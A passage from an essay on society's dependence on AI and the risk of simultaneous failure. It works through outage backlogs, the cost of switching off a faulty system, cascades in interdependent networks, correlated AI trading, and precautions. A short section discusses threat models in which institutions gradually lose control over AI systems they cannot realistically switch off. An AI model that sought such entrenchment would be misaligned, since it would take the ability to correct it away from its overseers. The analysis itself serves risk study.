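Average delays are a poor measure of harm to the patients who suffer most. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, collected 132 kinds of harm from 59 published studies and another 184 reports from the discussion site Reddit. Patients at risk included those with strokes, for whom minutes matter, and those with cancer, who needed machines that have no manual version. The studies measured such different things that Straw and colleagues could not combine them into a rate of harm, and a Reddit post cannot establish what caused a patient's death.

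### The backlog

Work that people cannot do during an outage often still has to be done when the system comes back. Suppose people alone can do 20% of the normal load and the outage lasts eight hours. They do the equivalent of 1.6 hours of normal work, which leaves 6.4 hours undone. If the organisation then has 10% spare capacity, it clears 0.1 hours of old work per hour, so it needs 64 hours to catch up, or eight working days for an office that works eight hours a day.

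In general, if people can do a share *h* of the normal load, the outage lasts *D* hours and the spare capacity afterwards is *s*, the time needed to clear the backlog is

(1 − *h*)*D*/*s*.

| Share people can do by hand | Work left after 8 hours | Time to clear, 5% spare | 10% spare | 20% spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4 h | 128 h | 64 h | 32 h |
| 50% | 4 h | 80 h | 40 h | 20 h |
| 80% | 1.6 h | 32 h | 16 h | 8 h |

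Customers face delays long after an outage ends. If an organisation has 20% manual capacity and 10% spare capacity, and staff take tasks in order of arrival, a task that arrives a full day after an eight-hour outage ends still waits more than three and a half hours. If another eight-hour outage comes before the 64 hours needed to clear the backlog are up, the new backlog adds to the old one, so an organisation that has such an outage more than once every three days never catches up.

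Staff cope much better if they have the authority to postpone or drop work. If a fifth of the tasks are urgent, those tasks hardly wait when staff do nothing else, but some wait for more than six hours when staff take everything in order. Dropping tasks for good also shortens the recovery. If half of the postponed work is no longer worth doing once the machine is working again, the backlog takes 32 hours to clear instead of 64. Overtime also helps, and Norsk Hydro's staff worked weekends, but people who have spent days doing a machine's work may be too tired to do much more.

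### Returning to the machine

A restored system has only the records from before the failure, so staff have to enter the work they have since done on paper, which adds to the backlog. If entering a task takes a quarter of the time the task normally takes, the 1.6 hours of work in the example above add 0.4 hours, and clearing the whole backlog takes 68 hours.

Until staff have copied the paper notes into the computer, its records are dangerous to act on. A nurse might give a patient a drug at two o'clock and note it on paper. If the computer comes back at three, it will list the dose as overdue, and a second nurse may give it again. An AI agent would be more dangerous than a list because it could act on hundreds of outdated records within minutes of starting up. The safe order is to update the records before letting the agent act, but the backlog gives managers a strong reason to start the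 agent first.

Improvised work also leaves errors to correct later. Norsk Hydro had to pay 5,000 employees in Brazil two days after the attack, so it copied the previous month's pay and removed people who had left. Its chief information officer called the result "about 90% accurate". If he meant that one payment in ten was wrong, about 500 people needed a correction. By 5 April output was near normal, but reporting, billing and invoicing were still late, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 5* (2019). Three weeks after the attack, the company had only four working PCs in the United States, because specialists had to check each machine before it could rejoin the network.

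People can also forget to hand the work back to the machine. On the day of the 2003 blackout, an analyst at the regional grid coordinator switched off the automatic mode of a monitoring tool to correct an error, then forgot to switch it back on. The coordinator, which was supposed to watch over FirstEnergy, therefore lacked a working picture of the network for much of that afternoon.

### Switching off a system that still works

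Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation that knows an AI system is faulty may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop it, but find this increasingly hard in practice because it has no workable alternative. Their argument is conceptual and includes no real case, but simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose an insurer's AI system handles 1,000 claims an hour, and handling each one is worth $10. A fault makes the system mishandle 2% of them, and each mistake costs $300. The system then produces $10,000 of value an hour and does $6,000 of damage, for a net gain of $4,000. If people can handle only 200 claims an hour, they produce $2,000 even if they make no mistakes, so the insurer does better by leaving the faulty system on. If they could handle 500, they would produce $5,000, and the insurer should switch it off. The break-even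 point is 400 claims an hour, or 40% of the system's volume.

The insurer will wait even longer if other people bear the damage. If customers absorb two-thirds of the cost of each mistake, the insurer loses only $2,000 an hour to the fault, so it gains from stopping only if its staff can handle more than 80% of the claims. A regulator could order it to stop. But if many insurers use the same model, the order would send all their claims back to people at once, so the regulator would have good reason to hesitate too. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 came too soon after the model's release to test this.

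Postponed claims are not lost, so a short stop does less harm than the example implies. But nobody knows at the start how long a repair will take. If it takes two weeks and people can do 20% of the work, the insurer will have more than 11 days of claims waiting, and with 10% spare capacity it will need 112 days to clear them.

Norsk Hydro shows that an organisation can shut down something it badly needs. The attackers disabled 2,700 PCs, but the company cut off all 35,000 employees by taking the network offline. The man who did this had a written procedure to follow, and computers were visibly failing around him. A manager whose AI system is right 98% of the time has no such signal. If she stops it, everyone will see the backlog, but most of the mistakes she prevents would have stayed hidden. Stopping can also be dangerous. Molland said that heavy machinery could cause severe accidents if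 it lost power in an uncontrolled way (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, written for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery).

Authority to stop a system is also not enough to deal with its failure. Switching off a faulty credit model does not withdraw the refusals it has already sent or stop another company's software from using the scores it produced last week. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Even with the legal power to order a stop, somebody has to notice the fault, find every place where the system or its results are in use, and keep essential work going in the meantime.

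Often an organisation can return only part of the work to people. If all the system's mistakes occur in one recognisable tenth of the insurer's claims, such as those with handwritten documents, staff can take over those 100 claims an hour and leave the other 900 to the system. A manual capacity of 20% is then more than enough. But the insurer must first find out which claims the fault affects, which requires somebody to check a sample of the system's decisions by hand.

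## Could a simultaneous failure become a catastrophe?

An insurer with months of unpaid claims is in serious trouble, but its customers still have water, food and electricity. A failure becomes a catastrophe when services like those stop in many places for long enough to kill large numbers of people, or to do damage that a society needs years to repair. No recorded AI failure has come close to that. The argument that one could has four premises:

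1. Many critical services depend on the same AI models, suppliers or equipment.
2. A shared failure can last longer than the reserves that keep those services going.
3. People cannot replace enough of what the machines were doing.
4. The damage feeds on itself, because each service that stops makes others stop.

Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at each step of a chain like this, because showing that a failure can start does not show that it will spread or that nobody can stop it. If each of the four premises has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is one in 16. At 10% each, it is one in 10,000. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so any single number for the risk is close to a guess.

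### Do critical services share AI?

In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models, mostly from the US and China, support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one model can reach every application built on it. Regulators and developers struggle to find out where a model is used. Models are also difficult to repair after release, because repairs interrupt the services that rely on them. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a problem for governments to manage, and do not estimate how likely such a failure is or how bad it would be. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that there was little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure.

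A hospital can use an AI model without depending on it. One model might draft discharge letters and another might set drug doses, and only the second could kill patients by stopping. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average of 13% of EU companies outside finance used any form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier. The report was written by advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. The share is surely higher now, but it doesn't show how many companies depend on AI.

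The premise is therefore fairly convincing for office work and much less so for pumps and circuit breakers. But dependence can be indirect. A water company with no AI in its pumps may still rely on a supplier whose AI system schedules chlorine deliveries.

### Hours of failure, days of reserve

Batteries, fuel tanks and stocks of medicine keep a service going for a while after something it needs has stopped. The technical AI outages described so far ended within hours, and most critical services can survive that long. This is probably the best evidence against the argument that a simultaneous failure could become a catastrophe.

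The long interruptions came from decisions to suspend service. The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Apollo Go's robotaxis failed in a single evening but then took no passengers in Wuhan for about four months. A loss of AI that lasted weeks would more likely follow a security scare or a war than an ordinary bug. Anthropic's customers could still use its other models in June, but if a government feared that all leading models shared a flaw, it might leave customers no alternative.

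A record of short outages is also weak evidence about rare long ones. Suppose a provider has had 300 outages, all shorter than a day. The statistical "rule of three" gives a 95% upper limit of 3/300, or 1%, on the chance that the next outage lasts a day or longer. A provider with two outages a week could therefore still have about one that long each year.

Reserves also run out sooner when the same failure affects suppliers. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can run for weeks if a tanker refills the tank every other day. If the fuel company loses its scheduling system in the same failure and deliveries stop, the hospital has only three days. But the company could dispatch tankers by telephone, and a hospital would be a high priority.

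### Can people step in?

The Ukrainian distributors restored power by hand within hours, while many of Norsk Hydro's plants struggled because nobody could see the orders. People need to do only the essential part of the work to avert a catastrophe. If a fifth of a transport network's deliveries are food, fuel and medicine, and people can organise a third of all deliveries by hand, the result is a recession rather than a famine. If they can organise only a tenth, people will go without essentials.

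The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems no amount of skill would be enough to prevent accidents. He developed the idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

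Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It was complex, meaning its parts could affect one another in ways the designers had not foreseen and the operators could not see. It was also tightly coupled, meaning one step followed another quickly, with little time to stop and think. He argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have prevented. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices do not solve the problem, since they add more parts that can interact.

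Perrow also thought that the two properties need opposite kinds of management, and that an organisation could not provide both. In his view, people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but have to follow rehearsed orders from the centre immediately when it is tightly coupled.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, answered by studying organisations that seemed to manage it, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their cases included air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. The crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small errors as warnings. On a carrier, orders normally come from the top, but even the most junior sailor on deck can halt the landings if they see a danger.

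The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of alarming near misses, which he thought fitted Perrow's theory better. But no weapon had gone off by accident, which one side can attribute to skill and the other to luck. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it doesn't predict how often accidents should happen.

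*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) extends Perrow's idea to AI. If AI turned the whole world into one tightly coupled complex system, his theory would imply that we should expect catastrophic failures by default. It is very uncertain whether AI will do this. Most office work is loosely coupled. An invoice, for example, can wait until Monday. Office work would become more tightly coupled if firms let AI agents act on one another's output within seconds and stopped keeping stock or spare staff.

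The Berkeley research gives good reason to think that a single power company can prepare for losing its AI, but much less reason to think that a whole economy can. An aircraft carrier has one captain, a crew that rehearses together and a budget that does not depend on profit. A simultaneous AI failure would affect thousands of firms that have never practised together, and many of them would have adopted AI partly to save money on the spare staff that high reliability requires.

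### When two networks depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) showed mathematically how this kind of mutual dependence could turn damage into sudden collapse.

Their model has two networks, one of power stations and one of computers, each with its nodes linked at random. Every node is paired with one in the other network, and it works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. If some power stations fail at random, their partner computers fail too, and so does any station cut off from the main cluster. Losing those stations takes out more computers, which breaks up the communication network, which stops more stations, and so on until nothing further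 fails.

If a share *p* of the nodes survives the initial damage and each node has *k* links on average, the share *P* still working at the end satisfies

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of a node's links leads to the main cluster. It is squared because a node and its partner must each be connected. The equation for a single network is the same without the square. The table gives the solutions for networks with four links per node.

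| Nodes removed at random | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

With up to 30% of their nodes lost, the interdependent networks do only moderately worse than a single network. They collapse completely when the loss reaches between 38% and 39%, whereas a single network keeps a main cluster until three-quarters of its nodes are gone. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes this abrupt collapse as how the vulnerability of interdependent networks appears.

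The loss of a few nodes can bring everything down only in networks already close to the threshold, though people often leave out this condition when they summarise the result. The threshold is *p* = 2.4554/*k*, where *p* is the fraction of nodes left after the initial loss and *k* is the average number of links per node. A loss of 2% is enough when nodes average two and a half links, but with four links it takes a loss of nearly two-fifths.

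Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which protect a single network against random damage, make interdependent networks more fragile. A hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail along with it. AI could plausibly have the same weakness, since a model with thousands of business customers could depend on one badly maintained cooling system.

But the model has serious faults as a description of real infrastructure. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) uses data on the Polish power grid, which has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, so each node has 2.42 links on average. By the formula above, two randomly linked networks that sparse could not work together even with no failures, but Poland's grid works because engineers did not lay it out at random.

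Failures also spread differently in a real grid. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines and may overload a line hundreds of miles away rather than a neighbouring one. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack had already concluded in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010) that judging a grid only by the shape of its network can be misleading.

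Korkali and colleagues added the physics of power flow and let a control centre use the communication network to see overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before those lines failed. They then removed 5% of the nodes and varied how many power nodes had a communication link.

| What happens when part of the other network fails | Effect of more links between the networks |
|---|---|
| Communications keep working on batteries | Less vulnerable |
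| Communications fail in proportion to the local loss of power | Less vulnerable |
| Power nodes stop as soon as they lose communications | More vulnerable |

Korkali and colleagues call the last design unrealistic for a power grid, because engineers take care to avoid it. For AI, the table suggests a useful way to test any critical service, by asking whether it would keep running less well without its AI system or stop. An AI system that advises a control room is like the upper rows. One that operates the equipment with no manual backup is like the bottom row, and Norsk Hydro's missing buttons show that firms do sometimes build such systems.

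In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) modelled load as grains of sand. A node that receives more than it can hold topples and passes its grains to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. Adding a few links between two networks cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, since each could absorb the other's overflow, but adding many more raised that chance again. The links also made larger cascades possible across the two networks together, so the first few links could make each network safer while making the whole more dangerous. Rival AI providers that take one another's displaced users may be in a similar position.

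Cascades in such models are usually small but occasionally enormous. In the standard version, the chance that a cascade exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to the square root of that size, up to about the size of the network. A cascade a hundred times larger is therefore only ten times rarer. Nobody has shown that AI failures behave like this, but if they did, years of only small failures would be weak evidence that a huge one won't happen.

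### Traders that sell together

The most developed evidence on automated systems that react to one another comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, American share prices crashed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the US regulators' investigation, a large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to the volume of trading and regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few real buyers had appeared. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Then the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to rise.

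The flash crash supports the claim that damage can feed on itself too fast for people to intervene. It also shows that such a loop can end quickly once something interrupts it. Cecchetti and colleagues judge that flash crashes have so far had limited effects and involved few institutions, but they think AI could make other parts of the financial system react as fast as high-speed traders.

They trace financial crises to five sources: promises to repay quickly that are backed by assets nobody can sell quickly, exposure to the same risk, links between institutions, services with no substitute, and debt. They then ask which features of AI would make each source worse. The use of similar models contributes to four of the five. If many funds get the same advice, they sell the same assets together, and debt increases how much they have to sell. Suppose a fund holds $100 of assets against $90 of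 debt, so $10 is its own money. If prices fall by 2%, it has $98 of assets and $8 of its own money. To restore the original ratio between the two, it must sell $18 of assets, which pushes prices down further.

This describes possible mechanisms but does not measure how strong they are. Cecchetti and colleagues include complete reliance on AI, in which people can no longer do the work themselves, only as a possible future feature. They conclude, with qualifications, that the tools regulators already have for financial crises are sufficient if refined, for example with better automatic trading halts. That conclusion gives little support to predictions that AI will cause the financial system to collapse.

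Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, do offer a number. They estimate that AI makes losses in extreme market events 18% to 54% larger. The calculation starts from a feedback loop. If each round of damage causes a further round *r* times as large, the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which adds up to

1/(1 − *r*)

times the original damage, provided *r* is below 1. Meng and Chen set

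*r* = φρβ/λ′,

where φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ is the similarity of their signals, β is the extent to which prices feed back into the real value of companies, and λ′ is the effect of trading on prices. They use a φ of 0.70, a ρ of 0.60 and a β of 0.28, whose product is about 0.12. Their range for *r*, 0.15 to 0.35, then implies a λ′ between about 0.34 and 0.78, and gives total damage of 1.18 to 1.54 times the original.

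The estimate depends heavily on β. If β is zero, *r* is also zero, and AI amplifies nothing in this model, however similar the investors are. Meng and Chen inferred β from how long prices stay away from estimates of companies' value, and they acknowledge that investors who simply learn slowly would produce the same pattern. The 70% adoption figure comes from trends in funds' holdings, but adoption reached only about 40% in Meng and Chen's 20-year simulation. Using that share in the formula, with everything else unchanged, reduces the extra loss to between 10% and 25%.

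The formula also divides by λ′, so a low λ′ makes the feedback stronger. This is odd, because a low λ′ means that trades hardly move prices, which ought to weaken the feedback. In places, Meng and Chen call λ′ market depth, which is the opposite of how they define it. Unless there is a good explanation for this, the range of 18% to 54% deserves little confidence.

The evidence from real markets is more modest. Meng and Chen examined 99.5 million records of large American investors' holdings and found that the average similarity between portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the following years, on a scale where 1 means identical. The records are quarterly, so they cannot show whether AI traders sell together within minutes. The minute-by-minute figures for the crashes come from the model, not from market data.

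Even at the top of the range, the crash would be worse but would not end the financial system. If the worst events used to push prices 20% away from their proper value, they would now push them 24% to 31% away. But if *r* were 0.9, the damage would be ten times the original, and at 1 the sum would have no limit.

### People also fail together

Meng and Chen's model assumes that human investors make independent mistakes, but the bank runs of the 1930s show that real investors do not. In 2008, bankers all over the world held the same bad mortgages. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that people in finance learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four suppliers already provide more than half of the software for managing financial risk. It would therefore be fairer to compare AI's shared errors with people's shared errors.

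There is some evidence that AI users remain unusually alike in a crisis. Meng and Chen found that in turbulent quarters, differences in returns grew by 41% among investors who did not use AI but by only 8% among those who did, an increase that could be due to chance. But their data include few crises, and they acknowledge that this limits the test.

Automation also prevents failures, and prevented failures don't appear in lists of incidents. Suppose people working without AI cause 100 serious accidents a year in some industry, and AI reduces this to 20 but adds a 1% chance each year of a joint failure. Over a century, AI would prevent 8,000 accidents and cause one joint failure on average. AI would make the industry safer overall unless that failure did more harm than the 8,000 accidents would have done.

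A simultaneous failure could not do much harm in most uses of AI, which is why I-beams and elevators are poor analogies for chatbots.

A broken beam or lift cable can immediately kill the people who rely on it, while a chatbot failure usually just delays routine work such as sending an email. Failures in emergency dispatch or power control are more worrying, because many failures at once can do more harm than the same number spread over time. Hospitals can treat the victims of 8,000 accidents over a century, but not if they all arrive in the same week.

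Preventing small failures can also make large ones worse. Brummitt and colleagues found that the networks that did most to suppress their smallest cascades had more of the largest. They compared this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets dead wood build up and fuel a huge one. With AI, the risk would build up over years without failures, as people lost skills and managers cut reserves that had not been needed.

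### Does the world become more fragile?

Manheim (2020) extends this worry to the whole of civilisation in *The fragile world hypothesis*. As quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

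Manheim presents this as a possible case of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world governed itself very differently. Bostrom's best-known examples involve a dangerous invention, such as a weapon of mass destruction anybody could make at home. In a fragile world, the danger comes from the way useful systems depend on one another, even if no single invention is dangerous, so banning a particular technology would not remove it.

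Firms have a motive to make the world more fragile in this way, because each saves money by cutting stock, spare staff and manual controls, while other people bear much of the harm if everything fails together. But that motive alone does not make collapse nearly certain. If the chance of collapse is 1% every year, the total chance reaches 63% over one century and more than 99% over five centuries. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth each year, the total never exceeds about 18%, however long civilisation lasts. The hypothesis therefore requires fragility to grow, or at least not shrink quickly, for a very long time.

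There are reasons to doubt that it will. Societies often respond to disasters by adding protections, as China did with its safety standard for automated driving. Trade can also bring food to a region whose harvest has failed, although it exposes that region to failures elsewhere. Manheim's hypothesis is a good reason to measure how dependence and reserves change, but it is not a forecast about AI.

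### Long disruption and permanent loss

Some people worry that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of its future prospects. To cause one, a simultaneous failure would have to do far more than interrupt essential services for a month. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and very different circumstances, and that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill them all. Anyone who argues that humanity would go extinct has to explain why rescue, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. The loss of AI alone does not seem enough to cause that, since humanity lived without AI until recently.

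Recovery would be easier now than in a few decades, when most people who learned their jobs without AI will have retired. In Meng and Chen's simulation, investors took about eight years to move from varied methods to a market dominated by AI. Moving back took more than 15 years because their own judgement had deteriorated. The investors did eventually recover, though the exact figures mean little outside the model.

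Hacker and colleagues' criteria for systemic risk include the scale of the damage, harm to society as a whole, complexity and potential irreversibility. A failure can be severe on the first three criteria without being irreversible. If the water supply of several large cities stopped for two weeks, many people could die, but the cities could have clean water again a month later.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could permanently lose control without any sudden disaster. Institutions could hand over one important decision after another to AI systems until nobody could realistically take them back. Dependence matters in that case too, but we can learn little about it from outages, because the AI systems would keep working.

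## Which precautions work, and what do they cost?

A precaution against simultaneous failure costs money every year, but a firm may need it for only a few hours in a decade, so a manager who cuts it will look sensible most of the time. Large failures are also too rare for researchers to compare the organisations that prepared with those that didn't. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, accidents and other industries, and nobody seems to have run a controlled test of these precautions during a real AI outage.

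### Finding what services share

A firm can't separate its backup from its main service until it knows what the two have in common. To find out, staff can list the firm's essential services, the models behind each one, and the company, cloud region and network that each model relies on. Anything listed under both the main service and its backup could cause both to fail together.

Many firms have much of this information but keep it in separate places. Shelby argues that the committees that check AI systems for accuracy and fairness rarely share a register with the teams that plan for disruption. A bank may know that its credit model is fair but have no record of which services would stop if the model stopped working. The list should group systems by supplier as well as by task. The European Central Bank found that financial firms using the same AI technology can face the same risks even when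 they use it for different things, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

Outside suppliers are already important in finance. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on such failures in finance (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). A map of suppliers might well miss the causes of the other two-thirds.

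The firm's own part of the work takes little staff time. If it has 30 essential services and each takes two days to map, the first map takes 60 working days. Getting suppliers to say what they rely on is harder. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that each company in an AI supply chain tends to keep its knowledge of risks to itself, probably for commercial reasons, so nobody knows all the risks.

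Insurers could pool information from many firms. Trout and colleagues want them to track their exposure to leading AI models across all their policies, partly with usage data from the model providers. They cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. An attacker could also use the pooled data to choose targets, so whoever holds it has to protect it.

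Mapping shared dependencies prevents joint outages only if the firm then acts on what it finds, for example by moving one of two services out of a data centre they share. In the earlier example of two services that are each down 1% of the time, cutting the shared part of the downtime from 10% to 1% reduces joint outages from 9.5 hours a year to 1.7.

### Models that fail on different cases

Buying models from different companies does little to stop them from making the same mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

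Their benchmark is a set of models that each learned from separate data. If one such model gets a particular case wrong with probability *q*, then *k* of them all get it wrong with probability

*q*ᵏ.

With a *q* of 10%, three models that fail independently all fail together 0.1% of the time. Whether models trained on the same data can come close to this rate depends on where their errors come from.

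Some errors come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers that a model starts from. Training again on the same data with new random numbers may produce a model that gets right a case the first one got wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works well if the training method is "replicable", meaning that it nearly always produces the same model from different samples of data as long as the random numbers stay the same. Because the sample hardly affects the result, the errors must depend mostly on the random numbers, which the developer can easily change. The chance that every model fails then shrinks exponentially as the developer trains more of them.

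Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining does not help with those. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of reliable borrowers with unusual records, and a lender trains its models on 1,000 past applicants. The chance that the data contain nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, however many models the lender trains, all of them may reject these people. The lender needs about 4,600 past applicants to get the chance of missing the group below 1%, and about 6,900 to get it below 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can avoid this need for more data.

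Using several models helps much less when some of their errors come from gaps in the data they share. If a model wrongly rejects 10% of good borrowers, and half of those rejections come from such gaps, every model trained on that data will reject the same 5% or so of good borrowers.

The method would suit credit scoring or hiring, where training a model can be cheap. A vendor with 20 client banks could give each bank its own version, so that a borrower wrongly rejected by one bank has a real chance at another. The vendor would then have 20 models to test and repair, losing part of the advantage that Hedden and Raghavan see in a common model. Retraining a leading language model several times would be very expensive. Cohen and colleagues' main proofs also concern yes-or-no classification and do not show how much today's language models would gain.

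Diversity protects better against outages, provided the alternatives are already in use. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once. Its chief legal officer said this design is meant to keep payments moving (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). To survive the loss of any one cloud, a firm that uses two needs twice its normal capacity, since either must be able to carry the full load. A firm that uses three needs only one and a half times its normal capacity, since each must be able to carry half the load, but it also has to keep its software working on all three.

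### Failing in stages

Graceful degradation works best when a provider or firm has decided beforehand which work to do first. Suppose an AI service loses 40% of its capacity, and a fifth of its requests are urgent. If it turns requests away at random, it rejects 40% of the urgent ones. If it serves urgent requests first, it can answer all of them and half of the rest. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as urgent, because every customer has a reason to claim priority. A provider could charge more for priority, but then a rich advertising agency might be served before a poor hospital.

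A firm can make similar plans for its own work. If its main model fails, it might switch to a smaller model on its own computers, then have people do urgent tasks by hand and postpone the rest. Korkali and colleagues' simulations of power grids support this approach, since links between networks did harm only when a loss of communications stopped the equipment outright. But each stage needs maintenance and testing, and Perrow would add that extra parts bring new ways to fail.

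A limit on downtime doesn't catch errors that cause no outage, so these need a different trigger. Shelby gives the example of a lender that starts serving a new kind of customer. Its credit model still answers every request on time, but the scores become less and less accurate. Shelby proposes that the firm decide in advance how inaccurate the scores may become before it treats the service as failed.

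Suppose the lender has people check 200 decisions a week, and the model normally gets 2% wrong. The checkers will find about four errors in an ordinary week. If the lender intervenes when they find ten or more, it will have a false alarm once every two or three years. If the error rate rises to 6%, the lender has about a three-in-four chance of noticing in the first week. At ten minutes each, the checks take 33 hours a week, or most of one employee's time. They also give that employee practice, if she makes her own decision before looking at the model's.

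### Stopping early

Suspending a service early keeps a small backlog from growing, but in the San Francisco blackout Waymo suspended its service only after its operators had fallen behind. The trigger for suspension should be the number of requests, since waiting times give very little warning.

An early trigger causes false alarms. If each of 829 cars earns $40 an hour, a two-hour suspension costs about $66,000 in lost fares. If only one suspension in ten prevents a serious jam, the company loses about $660,000 for every jam it avoids. Withdrawing a third of the cars would cost a third as much and might be enough. The company may still find this expensive, because other people bear the harm when an ambulance gets stuck behind its cars.

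The best evidence that a short stop can work comes from the flash crash of 2010, when prices began to recover after a five-second pause in trading. Few services can stop with so little disruption. An emergency ward, for example, can't send its patients home while it fixes its software.

### Warnings that fit the person

Carmakers could replace a fixed seven-second warning with one whose length the car sets from each driver's predicted takeover time. According to Liang and colleagues, many studies have confirmed that drivers' physical readiness and gaze direction help predict takeover time. Heart rate and similar signals are less dependable.

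Road conditions and preferences also matter. Liang and colleagues cite one study that found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h, and another in which older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

An adaptive warning can tolerate some error in its prediction. If the car allows a six-second buffer for the manoeuvre, it can underestimate takeover time by two seconds and still leave the driver four seconds. That was the shortest buffer that met the collision limit in the experiment described earlier. But the drivers who take longest to respond probably need longer buffers too, so the same underestimate would be more dangerous for them. Liang and colleagues think adaptive warnings are promising but need more testing. The cars would also need cameras that monitor the driver constantly, and a better estimate of takeover time does not help if the car detects the hazard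 too late.

An AI agent can adapt in a similar way when it asks for help with a single case, for instance by asking earlier if the case is long or the employee is busy. In an outage the agent cannot warn anybody, so whatever the employee needs to know must already be recorded somewhere other than the provider's computers. In the earlier example of 200 refunds, the agent could have kept the company's list at most one payment behind by updating it after each payment. This would take 200 updates instead of ten, which costs almost nothing and is probably the best value of these precautions.

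### Days without AI

Practice without AI makes results slightly worse most of the time in exchange for better results in an outage. Suppose AI raises the accuracy of a team's decisions by 4 percentage points, and the team works without it on 5% of days. The average cost is 5% of 4 points, or 0.2 points. Suppose also that without this practice, the team's unaided accuracy would fall by 6 points. If outages fill a share *f* of the time, practice gains 6*f* points on average, so it pays when

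6*f* > 0.2,

or when *f* is more than about 3.3%. That is 12 days a year, far more than any of the AI services described so far seems to lose.

| Days without AI | Accuracy AI adds | Loss of skill that practice prevents | Outage time needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 points | 6 points | 3.3%, or 12 days a year |
| 5% | 4 points | 3 points | 6.7%, or 24 days a year |
| 5% | 10 points | 6 points | 8.3%, or 30 days a year |
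| 2% | 4 points | 6 points | 1.3%, or 5 days a year |

Practice also becomes more expensive as AI improves, because the team gives up more accuracy on each day without it.

The argument for practice therefore rests mainly on rare takeovers where mistakes do unusual harm. If the AI is down 1% of the time, practice gains 0.06 points on average and loses 0.2. It is still worth having if a mistake during an outage does more than 3.3 times as much harm as one on a practice day. That seems unlikely for invoice processing but is quite likely for ambulance dispatch, because other services may be too busy during a widespread outage to correct dispatchers' mistakes.

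All these figures assume that practice prevents skill loss, which nobody has shown for people who work with AI, and it is unclear from the colonoscopy studies whether there is a lasting loss to prevent. If there is an even chance that the 6-point loss is real, the break-even point doubles to 6.7%. It is also unclear whether practising one day in 20 is enough to keep a skill, or whether one day in 50 would work as well.

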